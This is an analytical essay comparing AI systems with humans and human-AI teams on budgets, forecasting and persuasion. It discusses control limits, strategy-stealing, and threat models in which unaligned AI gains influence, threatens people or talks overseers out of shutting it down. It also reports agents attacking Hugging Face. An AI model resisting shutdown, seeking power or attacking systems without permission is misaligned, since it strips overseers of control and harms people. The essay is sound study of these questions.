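Running more copies of an AI helps less when the job needs different ideas. METR considers an agent that can improve a program more than a person can for $1,000, and asks why running it twice wouldn't double the gain. It compares improvements to apples on a tree. The agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, and a second copy with the same reach finds none left. People progress more slowly but can reach more of the tree. GPT-5's record on two-hour tasks is consistent with this. When it failed all six attempts at a task, a seventh copy would probably have failed too.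 Human employees have more varied weaknesses, so another employee has a better chance of succeeding where one has failed.

Coherence is the least certain of the supposed advantages. Copies of a model start with the same training, but each has its own instructions and sees different information. Two copies told to win the same contract for rival firms have opposed goals. Still, agents can cooperate without anyone asking them to, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Time horizons don't show how well AI collectives work, because they measure agents that work alone.

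The reply is more convincing about restraint than about performance. A corporation needs many people's help to do something terrible, and some of them may refuse or go to the police. This is one of the differences that Grace says an argument about AI should name. An AI collective has no such members unless its developers manage to train models that reliably refuse. So even if companies and AI collectives performed equally well, the record of companies would not show that the collectives were safe.

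### Matching a group with a group

The size of each side has to be chosen deliberately, because otherwise the result could come entirely from one side having more resources. A company whose staff outperform one AI agent may still be vulnerable, because a rival could run many agents for the price of that staff. The company may also be secure even if a thousand agents outperform one of its employees, since it could have hired a whole department for what the agents cost.

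If the human side of the comparison is a group, the AI side must be the collective of AI agents that the same resources could support. Resources include money, time until the deadline, and access to data, equipment and anything that requires a licence. Let H(B, T) be the best result that people can achieve with budget B by deadline T, and A(B, T) the best that AI agents can achieve on the same terms. AI outcompetes the group at that budget and deadline if A is greater than H. Both have to be estimated for the group as a whole. Multiplying one agent's result by the number of agents overestimates the total if copies duplicate one another's work, and multiplying one employee's result by the number of employees leaves out the time they spend in meetings.

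When the question is whether a company or an agency would do better to use AI in place of its staff, the comparison should give the AI and the staff equal resources. In an actual conflict, the two sides may have unequal resources. A regulator with fifty investigators may face a company that runs a million agents, and a comparison at equal cost would not show whether the regulator can cope. To answer that question, the comparison should give each side the resources it could actually use.

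In a hypothetical example, an insurer has 300 faults in its old claims software, and automatic tests can show whether a repair works. A contractor takes eight hours to repair each fault and charges $150 an hour, so each repair costs $1,200. The insurer has three weeks and $180,000, which pays for ten contractors working 40 hours a week. They repair 150 faults.

Suppose the available AI agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours. An attempt costs $36, which is 3% of the human price, and takes two hours. Running day and night, one agent can make 252 attempts in three weeks. If it tries 252 different faults, it repairs about 126. That is far more than one contractor's 15, but fewer than the 150 that all ten contractors repair together. The agent has used only about $9,000 of the $180,000, however, so this comparison doesn't show that AI beats individuals but not teams.

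For the same money, the insurer could buy 5,000 attempts, which twenty agents could make before the deadline. Multiplying by the success rate gives 2,500 repairs, more than eight times the number of faults. A better estimate has to allow for agents failing repeatedly on the same faults. Suppose, following GPT-5's pattern, that the agents can always repair 100 of the faults, never repair another 100, and succeed half the time on the remaining 100. Repeated attempts will then fix nearly all of the third group. After about a thousand attempts, costing $36,000, the agents will have repaired almost 200 faults, and spending the other $144,000 will add hardly any repairs.

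| Human side | AI side | Faults repaired by people | Faults repaired by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contractor | One agent | 15 | 126 |
| Ten contractors ($180,000) | One agent (about $9,000) | 150 | 126 |
| Ten contractors ($180,000) | Twenty agents (up to $180,000) | 150 | about 200 |
| Twenty contractors ($360,000) | Forty agents (up to $360,000) | 300 | about 200 |

The AI collective repairs more faults than the ten contractors on the same budget, but doubling the budget reverses the result, because people can repair the hundred faults that the agents can't. The two sides repair the same number at $240,000, the price of 200 human repairs. If the insurer had no automatic tests, the agents' first round would leave it with 300 attempted repairs, half of them wrong, and no cheap way to tell which.

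The insurer could also do better than either option in the table by letting the agents repair the first 200 faults for about $36,000 and paying contractors $120,000 to repair the rest. That would finish the whole job within the original budget. Grace says that the relevant opponents for advanced AI are humans equipped with the best AI and other tools, and a company that can hire people and run agents already fits that description.

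## Comparing AI with humanity and its AI tools

If one company can hire people and run AI agents, so can its rivals, its regulators and everyone else. When AI is compared with all of humanity, the human side includes a large share of the world's AI, and it isn't obvious how AI could ever get ahead of the human side.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI can't outcompete humans in any useful sense. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay in 2025. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades while people keep control of it.

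### From intelligence to power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. They reject the popular picture that places animals, humans and future AI on one scale of intelligence, with AI eventually far above us. Intelligence, they say, isn't well defined across species, let alone measurable on a single scale.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human power to knowledge and tools. Human biology has changed little since prehistoric times, yet people can now alter the planet's climate. In their view, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. They consider AI one more tool, so a better AI makes people more powerful. They also consider humans special because humans can absorb other intelligences into their own. They conclude that there is no "useful sense" of intelligence in which AI is more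 intelligent than people acting with the help of AI.

Grace's comparison of a Stone Age genius with a modern American starts from the same fact. She uses it to doubt that one clever system could achieve much by itself, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor use it to count AI tools on the human side of the comparison.

Their one concession is that people are slow. In chess, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it. But they think few real tasks need fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. When a task does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. They therefore expect AI to far outperform humans at relatively few real-world tasks, and predict that it won't do so at forecasting or persuasion.

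### The link they would break

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the worry about AI as a chain in which growing capabilities give AI systems more and more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, so preventing the loss of control requires breaking one of those two links.

People who expect superintelligence tend to doubt that anything can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power. They focus on alignment, getting AI systems to act as their developers or users intend, so that even a powerful system would do no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit how much power even very capable systems have.

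Suppose a city uses an AI system to pay its suppliers. The city can follow the security principle of least privilege and give the system access to only one account. It can add a circuit breaker that halts payments once they pass a daily limit. It can also delay each payment by a day so that the payment can be reversed, and use a simpler program to pass unusual invoices to an official. A much cleverer system would still have access to only one account. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, external to it. A system can't overcome external limits by improving its own design.

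This works only if owners keep the limits in place. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the strictest kind of control, in which a person approves every action, because usually either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. Looser limits have drawbacks too, and a city may drop the one-day delay if its suppliers complain about it.

Their answer is that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulation can address what the market doesn't. Self-driving cars fit this account. Waymo had the best safety record of the four companies they compare and pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They acknowledge that social media fits the account badly. It is hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, competition pushed companies to use these algorithms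 more and more, and regulators were slow to act. They leave military AI out of their analysis. People can probably break the link where failures are visible and the owner bears the consequences, but some of the most important uses of AI don't meet those conditions.

### Is the claim true by definition?

A 2026 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that the claim about people acting with AI is "approximately true by construction". If the human side consists of people plus AI, every improvement in AI also improves the human side.

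People who have an AI system can always leave it to work alone, so the best result they can achieve with it is at least as good as the best it can achieve by itself, however capable it becomes. This would still be true if people had stopped understanding anything the AI did, so it isn't evidence that they would remain in control.

According to the critique, AI systems can use tools too, and can absorb other intelligences more literally than a person can. An AI system could also hire people and other AI systems, much as powerful people who aren't physicists hire physicists.

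The critique also disputes that speed is the main human limitation. Predicting a protein's shape isn't a test of reaction time, yet by the critique's figures people levelled off at about 40% accuracy, while AlphaFold, an AI program from Google DeepMind, reached about 90%. This is good evidence against the claim about speed, but much weaker evidence that AI outcompetes people who have AI, because biologists use AlphaFold as a tool. They choose the proteins and can compare its predictions with laboratory measurements.

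An earlier critic, the blogger Scott Alexander, argued that there was no reason to expect evolution on the African savanna to have made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never treated human ability as a matter of biology. They don't regard human performance as fixed, and wrote that advances in AI can improve "both sides of the human-AI comparison".

Narayanan went further in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul that July. He described a race between people augmented by AI and AI systems acting alone. He thought people could make sure they win, but said it would take policy, politics and hard work. He also acknowledged that winning might become impossible in some distant future.

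This version of the claim describes a race, which one side can lose, so it could turn out to be false. That makes it more useful than the 2025 version. It still needs a way to tell people augmented by AI from AI acting alone, because otherwise people could win every time by letting the AI do everything and counting the result as human.

### People with machines against AI agents

In 2022, Grace made the related but more modest claim that AI agents may not be radically superior to people with non-agentic AI tools. An agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who had AI image generators. If people keep getting each new capability as a tool, agents may never get far ahead on important tasks.

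Agents would keep some advantages. An ability may have no tool version if training a system to have it always produces an agent. An agent can also fit every step of a job to the final goal, while a tool that handles one step has no information about that goal. An ability of one's own is also easier to use than a separate device. Someone quick at mental arithmetic uses it all the time when buying groceries, while other people don't bother to take out a calculator. But everybody uses a calculator for a large financial decision, so Grace expects this last advantage to matter mostly for brief, fast and unimportant tasks.

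She argues that a smaller gap puts less pressure on people to hand power to agents. People would lose control more slowly, and fairly mild measures, such as subsidies for human involvement, might be enough to prevent it. She doesn't conclude that people would win. An employer who can't trust an agent to behave predictably also has a reason to choose people with tools, even if they are slightly worse at the job.

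One reply is that the machines on the human side would have to be AI themselves, since a person with a spreadsheet won't keep up with an advanced agent. Grace's argument then depends on whether developers can build tools as capable as the agents, and whether they will. Another reply is that people may make the result worse by overruling a better system, as has happened in chess. People are sure of reaching M, in the algebra above, only if they know when to defer to the AI.

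The division between tools and agents has also become less clear since 2022. In his keynote, Narayanan credited coding agents with making language models so influential in software work. A programmer who gives an agent a task and reviews the code an hour later isn't directing each step, so the agent isn't strictly a tool, but it isn't acting on its own either. Sorting AI systems by type therefore doesn't tell us whether to count them on the human side of the comparison or the AI side.

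### Copying the AI's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines the main reason to think that people with good AI could compete with AI systems that pursue goals nobody wants. The name comes from a game theory argument, which shows that the second player in noughts and crosses can't have a method that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same method as if playing second, because an extra mark on the board never does any harm. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

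Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources and an equally capable aligned AI could use a matching strategy and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it, since they don't yet know everything they will want.

Suppose unaligned AI systems hold 1% of the world's resources and people hold the other 99%. Divide the people into 99 groups, each as well equipped as the AI. If the AI grows rich by building robot factories, each group can build them too. By symmetry, the AI should end up with about 1% of the influence.

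Christiano discusses many ways the assumption could fail. The most important is that alignment may be difficult. If people can't build aligned AI that is as capable as unaligned AI, their opponent has a cognitive advantage that they can't copy.

People are also physically fragile. An AI system could threaten to release a deadly virus, and people couldn't make the same threat against software. Unaligned systems may also care more about the distant future, and so save and invest while people spend. Christiano expects this to give them a one-time advantage that doesn't change how the contest works afterwards, although the advantage could still be large. In the discussion that followed, he added that people may not try. They may give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, or work on something other than alignment.

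Copying a strategy that people don't understand raises a further difficulty. If someone tells her AI to start a car company, it may do so even if a better strategist would not. Christiano suggests that she give broader instructions, such as to make money and keep her in control of the company and its profits. But he acknowledges that a user may be unable to tell whether she is in control. The AI would then have to judge that for her, and the argument works only if it does so faithfully.

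### Deciding which side an AI counts on

All these arguments risk double counting, because the same system may appear as both humanity's tool and its competitor. Someone might warn that AI is overtaking people because it writes most of a software company's code, then say that people can cope by using the same AI to review it. Both statements may be true, but anyone who adds up the two sides has counted the model's ability twice.

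It helps to count each use of a model separately. A copy that reviews code for a programmer can belong to the human side, while a copy that breaks into other companies' computers without anyone's permission belongs to the AI side. This doesn't settle the harder question of when the first copy is under human control.

People can exercise control through an AI system only if it works on the goals they set, and if they can notice and respond when it fails. So an AI system belongs on the human side of the comparison only to the extent that people can direct, check and replace it. Replacing it can mean switching to another system, doing the work themselves or doing without.

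The words "as far as" matter because a system can meet each condition partly. Suppose an automated AI laboratory that chooses its own projects discovers 60 promising antibiotics in a year. The world's public health institutes discover 20 with ordinary methods and another 50 with an AI program that designs drugs. The institutes' total of 70 puts them ahead. The table shows their total when the program fails one condition and meets the other two.

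| Condition | What goes wrong | Antibiotics that count for the institutes | Against the AI's 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None fails | Nothing | 70 | Ahead |
| Directing | The program's owner has set it to favour profitable drugs, so only 10 of its 50 designs are antibiotics | 30 | Behind |
| Checking | Chemists can't follow its reasoning, and the institutes have the capacity to test only 15 of its designs | 35 | Behind |
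| Replacing | The owner may withdraw it, and the next-best program would bring the total to 45 | 70 now, 45 without it | Ahead only while the owner allows it |

When people can't check the designs, the program is as productive as before, and all 50 may be excellent. Christiano described the choice people then face in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. In his example, an AI proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up many of the things the AI could have done for them.

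If the institutes approve the 35 untested designs, they may get 70 good antibiotics. But then the program determines which drugs patients take, and the institutes learn of a mistake from the patients. The extra 35 would be evidence that AI is good at designing drugs, but not that people are keeping up with it. To get ahead again while following the rule, the institutes would have to test 41 designs instead of 15, which they could do with more laboratories but not with a cleverer design program.

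An AI system that fails a condition for counting as one of humanity's tools doesn't automatically count as an opponent. A program that nobody can check, for example, is an opponent only if it acts against people or works for someone who does. Some AI will therefore belong to neither side, and the comparison will cover less of what matters as more of the world's work depends on such systems.

The rule also makes Narayanan's race possible to judge. AI counts as on people's side only if they can direct, check and replace it, so people can lose. The rule also keeps critics from treating every impressive AI system as a competitor, since AlphaFold, for example, meets these conditions fairly well.

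### Unequal access to the tools

"Humanity's AI tools" sounds like something everybody owns. We can use the earlier example of the 99 groups and the unaligned AI to see what happens when only some people have them. In this version, nobody fights, influence quadruples each round for anyone with the best AI, and everyone else's influence stays the same.

If no group has its own aligned AI, the unaligned AI's share of all influence rises from 1% to 72% in four rounds. If 30 groups have an aligned AI, the unaligned AI's share never rises much above 3%, so humanity as a whole keeps nearly all the influence. But the share held by the 69 groups without an aligned AI falls from 69% to less than 1%.

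Judging by the total, people have kept control, but most of them have lost nearly all their influence to other people. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, concentration of power and similar harms become far more important than the catastrophic risks. So humanity as a whole can keep up with AI while most people have reason to complain.

Unequal access also weakens people's defences. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will change employment slowly, but he is far more worried about safety, partly because new capabilities emerge that even developers didn't expect. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan answer that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. For years, automated programs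 have been better than unaided people at finding security flaws, and many are free. Defenders can often use them more effectively than attackers because they have deeper access to their own systems.

The reply works best for a company with a good security team. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. They add that when malware first spread across the internet, attackers were far ahead for a time, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. In 2026 they described schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and said existing programmes to help defenders were insufficient.

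A scanner doesn't make a hospital safer if nobody is there to run it. For the same reason, the human side of the comparison should include only the AI that the people in question have and can use before the deadline.

### When people do not act together

Humanity has no central authority that could direct all its AI towards one purpose. How much this matters depends on the task. One successful laboratory can develop a vaccine for everyone, so humanity does as well at that task as its best-equipped member. Keeping dangerous DNA away from terrorists requires every supplier to screen its orders, because a terrorist needs only one that doesn't. Success then depends on the most careless supplier, and giving better AI to the careful ones changes little.

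Kapoor and Narayanan recommend making societies more resilient, for example by screening DNA orders and helping small organisations repair their software. They prefer this to restricting who can have advanced AI, because restrictions rely on a single chokepoint and one technical breakthrough could undo them. But they admit that resilience needs many decision makers to work together, that the US federal government isn't known for being good at this, and that its record so far is underwhelming. An estimate of what humanity could do with its tools should be based on that record, without assuming that governments will suddenly cooperate.

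The strategy-stealing argument requires less cooperation, since each of the 99 groups only has to match the AI by itself, but it assumes that the groups keep their resources. Competing groups may be tempted to let an unaligned AI manage their affairs if it promises an advantage over their rivals. If 60 of the 99 do so and can't take their resources back, the AI controls 61% of the total. The remaining groups could then copy its strategy perfectly and still end up with only 39%.

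## A worked comparison: forecasting and persuasion

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that later experiments can at least partly test. The first was that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. The second was that the same would be true of persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argued that both tasks involve a lot of unavoidable error, because events and people are partly random, and that trained humans already perform close to the limit set by this error.

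The forecasting prediction specifies its unit of comparison. A bot that beats one skilled forecaster doesn't refute a claim about teams with tools. The word "meaningfully" is vaguer, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.)

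### How forecasts are scored

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a bot gives an event a 60% chance, a person gives it 80%, and it happens, the bot scores 0.16 and the person 0.04. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and bots, uses logarithms instead. On a yes-or-no question, its head-to-head score for a bot against a person is

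100 × (ln p_bot − ln p_person)

where each p is the probability that side gave to what actually happened. The bot in the example scores about −29. A score of zero means the two did equally well. Confident mistakes are expensive under this rule. A bot that gives 1% to something that happens, when a person gave it 20%, loses about 300 points on that question.

### One against one, and ten against ten

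In the tournament described in Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots forecast 297 questions about events in the first five months of 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver. Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their track record and clear reasoning, answered 99 of the same questions. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

In the individual ranking, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and the tenth finished below two bots. Metaculus ranks forecasters by total points, so missing questions hurts their ranking. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had a higher average score than six of the Pros but answered only 71 questions. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the exact order means little.

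Metaculus considers the comparison between teams more rigorous. It selected the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros didn't answer, then combined the ten bots' forecasts into one and the ten Pros' forecasts into another, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The bot team's average score against the Pro team was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). In the second quarter of 2025 it had been −20.03 over 93 questions (interval −28.63 to −11.41).

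If all the questions had been yes-or-no, these scores would mean that when the Pros gave a 60% chance to what happened, the bots typically gave it about 59% in 2026 and 49% in 2025. The 2026 interval includes zero, so the bots may have been as good as the Pros or slightly better. But it excludes a bot lead of more than 2.4 points, and a lead that small would be hard to call meaningful. The tournament therefore did not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

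It was only one tournament, though, and the four before it showed no steady trend. Many of its questions were also about business, technology or sport rather than geopolitics. The bot team did worse than the Pros on yes-or-no questions and better on numerical ones, but Metaculus warns that there were too few questions of each type to rely on this difference.

The result also depends on the size of the bot team. The best bot by itself scored −4.51 against the ten Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of more than ten did worse because the added bots were weaker.

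### The public and the Metaculus Cup

The ten Pros are a demanding standard. On Metaculus's running leaderboard, where models use a standard prompt, the Pros score 36, the community forecast (the combined forecast of the site's ordinary users) scores about 22, and the best model scores about 20. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass the community forecast by April and the Pros by mid-2027. By May, models with the standard prompt were close to the community forecast but hadn't passed it. Specialised bots, which add research steps and combine several models, do better than models with the standard prompt.

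Metaculus users forecast as a hobby and are probably much better at it than most people. The general public has already fallen behind. On ForecastBench, a separate benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's median forecast once ranked second only to that of expert forecasters, but it had dropped to 22nd by October 2025.

People and bots compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and a bot came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Metaculus users then put the chance of a bot winning the summer cup at 15%. A bot won it on 5 September, and other bots came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning bot's developer said he had spent less than 150 hours and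 a couple of thousand dollars on it.

The cup was the first of its kind that an AI won, but it is weaker evidence than the match between teams. The people who enter aren't necessarily the best forecasters, and with hundreds of entrants the winner needs luck as well as skill. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

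### Parity with superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with some of the best records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models. The one-sided p-value for its difference from the superforecasters was 0.41, so the data gave no good reason to think the two differed, though this doesn't prove they are equal. The Institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

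Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, where AI has an advantage because it can look up a lot of data. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and often require judgement about unusual events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on these questions too, which no AI system had done before.

The main caveat is that the human forecasts date from 2024. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 39 superforecasters made them all on 21 July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions had been resolved. Cassi's 2026 system answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Institute says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It has announced a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, but no results seem to be public yet.

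Dominus also points out that both the people and the AI systems had seen the market's estimate before they answered. On the market questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.017 better than the market's, and Cassi's was 0.022 better. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the estimate they had been shown. A prediction market combines the judgement of many traders, so both sides started with an institution's forecast and the best of them improved on it slightly. We can learn little from these results about how a person or an AI system would do without the market's estimate.

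The published scores can also change when the forecasts don't. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that the superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August, the same superforecaster forecasts scored 75.6. According to Dominus, the score fell because the index's reference pool of questions had changed.

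A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the benchmark compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which is itself an ensemble.

### Did the people have AI too?

Whether the Pros could use AI determines whether they represent humans alone or humans working with AI. Metaculus's Pros use language models, but it is unclear how much these ten relied on them for the 99 questions. Telling the Future says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and add to their own analysis. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's system like another professional forecaster.

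The Pro team is therefore best understood as ten people with AI tools. That makes the narrow result of −1.25 more striking, because people who could consult AI were barely ahead of AI working alone. The superforecasters on ForecastBench had at most the AI of July 2024. With the tools of 2026, they might do better than they did then.

Trials of people working with AI have mostly tested whether it helps them. In one trial with 991 people, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate. That result doesn't show whether people using the assistant forecast better than the assistant would have alone.

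Unanimous AI's *Hyperconnected Teams Outperform Prediction Markets by 7 Points in Forecasting Accuracy* describes a different kind of help, in which AI agents passed arguments between sports fans as they discussed basketball games in groups of 25 to 30 for five minutes. The groups' forecasts beat the prediction market Polymarket. However, the source is a press release by the company that sells the system, and forecasting basketball is very different from forecasting geopolitics.

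Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the best approach is to combine superforecasters with AI. That may be right, but the available trials don't test it. A proper test would give the same questions to Pros without AI, Pros with a leading forecasting system, and that system alone.

| Human side | AI side | Test | Result |
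|---|---|---|---|
| The public's median forecast | Language models | ForecastBench, October 2025 | The public ranked 22nd |
| Metaculus users, combined | One model with a standard prompt | Metaculus leaderboard, mid-2026 | People slightly ahead, 22 to 20 |
| Individual entrants | Individual bots | Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Bots came first, second and fifth |
| One Pro, probably with AI tools | One bot | Metaculus, spring 2026 | Nine of ten Pros beat every bot |
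| Ten Pros, combined | The best bot | Metaculus, spring 2026 | Pros ahead by 4.51 |
| Ten Pros, combined | Ten bots, combined | Metaculus, spring 2026 | Pros ahead by 1.25, too close to call |
| 39 superforecasters' median, from 2024 | Cassi's ensemble | ForecastBench, July 2026 | Likely parity |

The forecasting prediction has not failed so far, since no test here shows AI clearly ahead of a trained team. Astral Codex Ten uses forecasting to test whether there is something special about human level. If AI levels off near the best humans, that would support the idea that randomness sets a limit, but if it ends up far ahead, the idea was wrong. The blog expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two. Parity alone is consistent with both outcomes, because an AI that ends up far ahead would first have to reach human level.

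### Persuasion: the experiment

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

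The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The results below are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
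| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made more factual claims, but they became only slightly more persuasive, and that improvement could have been due to chance.

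Slowing down the AI made much more difference. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, whether or not the claims were accurate.

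The human unit in these experiments is one trained person without AI help during the conversation. The platform disabled copying and pasting, so nobody could use prepared paragraphs. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about trained people with simple tools, and especially about teams. Since AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of information, several people working on one conversation with a file of prepared arguments might reduce it, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test such a team.

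### Do donations test self-interest?

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with either an AI system or one of 18 professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

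Giving away money is against one's self-interest only in a narrow financial sense, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected this kind of test in 2025. They objected to an earlier study in which AI persuaded people to forfeit a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. A donor may want to give her pound away. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe the donation as low-stakes.

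A better test would be whether someone can be persuaded to reveal a password or send savings to a stranger, against her wishes and with real harm to her. Researchers can't ethically allow that harm, so evidence may have to come from simulations or records of fraud. The self-interest prediction remains largely untested.

However, its supporting argument looks weaker. If trained humans were already near the limit of persuasion, AI should not have moved opinions so much further than champion debaters did. The limit might be different when people have something to lose, but these experiments give no evidence of that.

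The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Participants from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

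### What parity means for control

If two forecasters are equally accurate, most customers will choose the cheaper and faster one. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while the AI company FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are the quickest buyers, and that Mantic has worked for the British government.

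A government that buys forecasts still chooses its own goals and policies. It can soon check short-term forecasts against what happens, and it can switch suppliers if the forecasts prove poor. Such a forecaster counts well enough as a tool on the human side if the test is whether people can direct, check and replace a system.

Policy advice is harder to check because ministers need to know what would happen if they raised a tax, but they see only the result of the choice they make. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but that its skill at conditional, causal and long-term forecasts remains uncertain. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them. A ministry that trusts AI on these questions because of its tournament record would be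 relying on evidence about a different task.

Persuasion can threaten control more directly than forecasting, since an AI system might try to avoid shutdown by talking its overseers out of it. The experiments compare AI with rival persuaders, but an overseer only needs to resist the system's arguments, perhaps with the help of colleagues and a rule that nobody can approve a risky action alone. The relevant comparison is therefore between the AI and the person or institution it is trying to persuade. A typical shift of 13 points on a policy question, most of which faded within months, doesn't show that AI could defeat such an institution.

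Worryingly for anyone in that position, participants in the experiments could hardly tell when their partner was making inaccurate claims. The correlation between the share of false claims and participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up was only 0.05.

Institutions can limit how AI persuades people even if no individual can match it. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg recommends limiting models to human speed and message length, which laboratories and regulators could do. Such a limit works only on services that comply, and it would make chatbots less useful for people who want long, fast answers.

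Many of those who gain from persuasive AI will be people. A political campaign with a better system could win over voters while keeping the system under its control. Hackenburg and colleagues add that if every campaign has access to the same models, power may go to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

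## Testing whether people still add anything to a human-AI team

A claim that doctors or programmers "do better with AI" usually compares them with doctors or programmers who have no AI. If the claim is true, the AI helps them. Testing whether they also improve on what the AI would do alone requires measuring the AI's performance without them.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish human augmentation, where the team beats the person alone, from human-AI synergy, where the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Only synergy shows that people still contribute skill. Suppose a radiologist finds 70% of the fractures in a set of X-rays, a program finds 90%, and the radiologist using the program finds 85%. The program has augmented the radiologist by 15 points, but the hospital would find more fractures by using the program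 alone.

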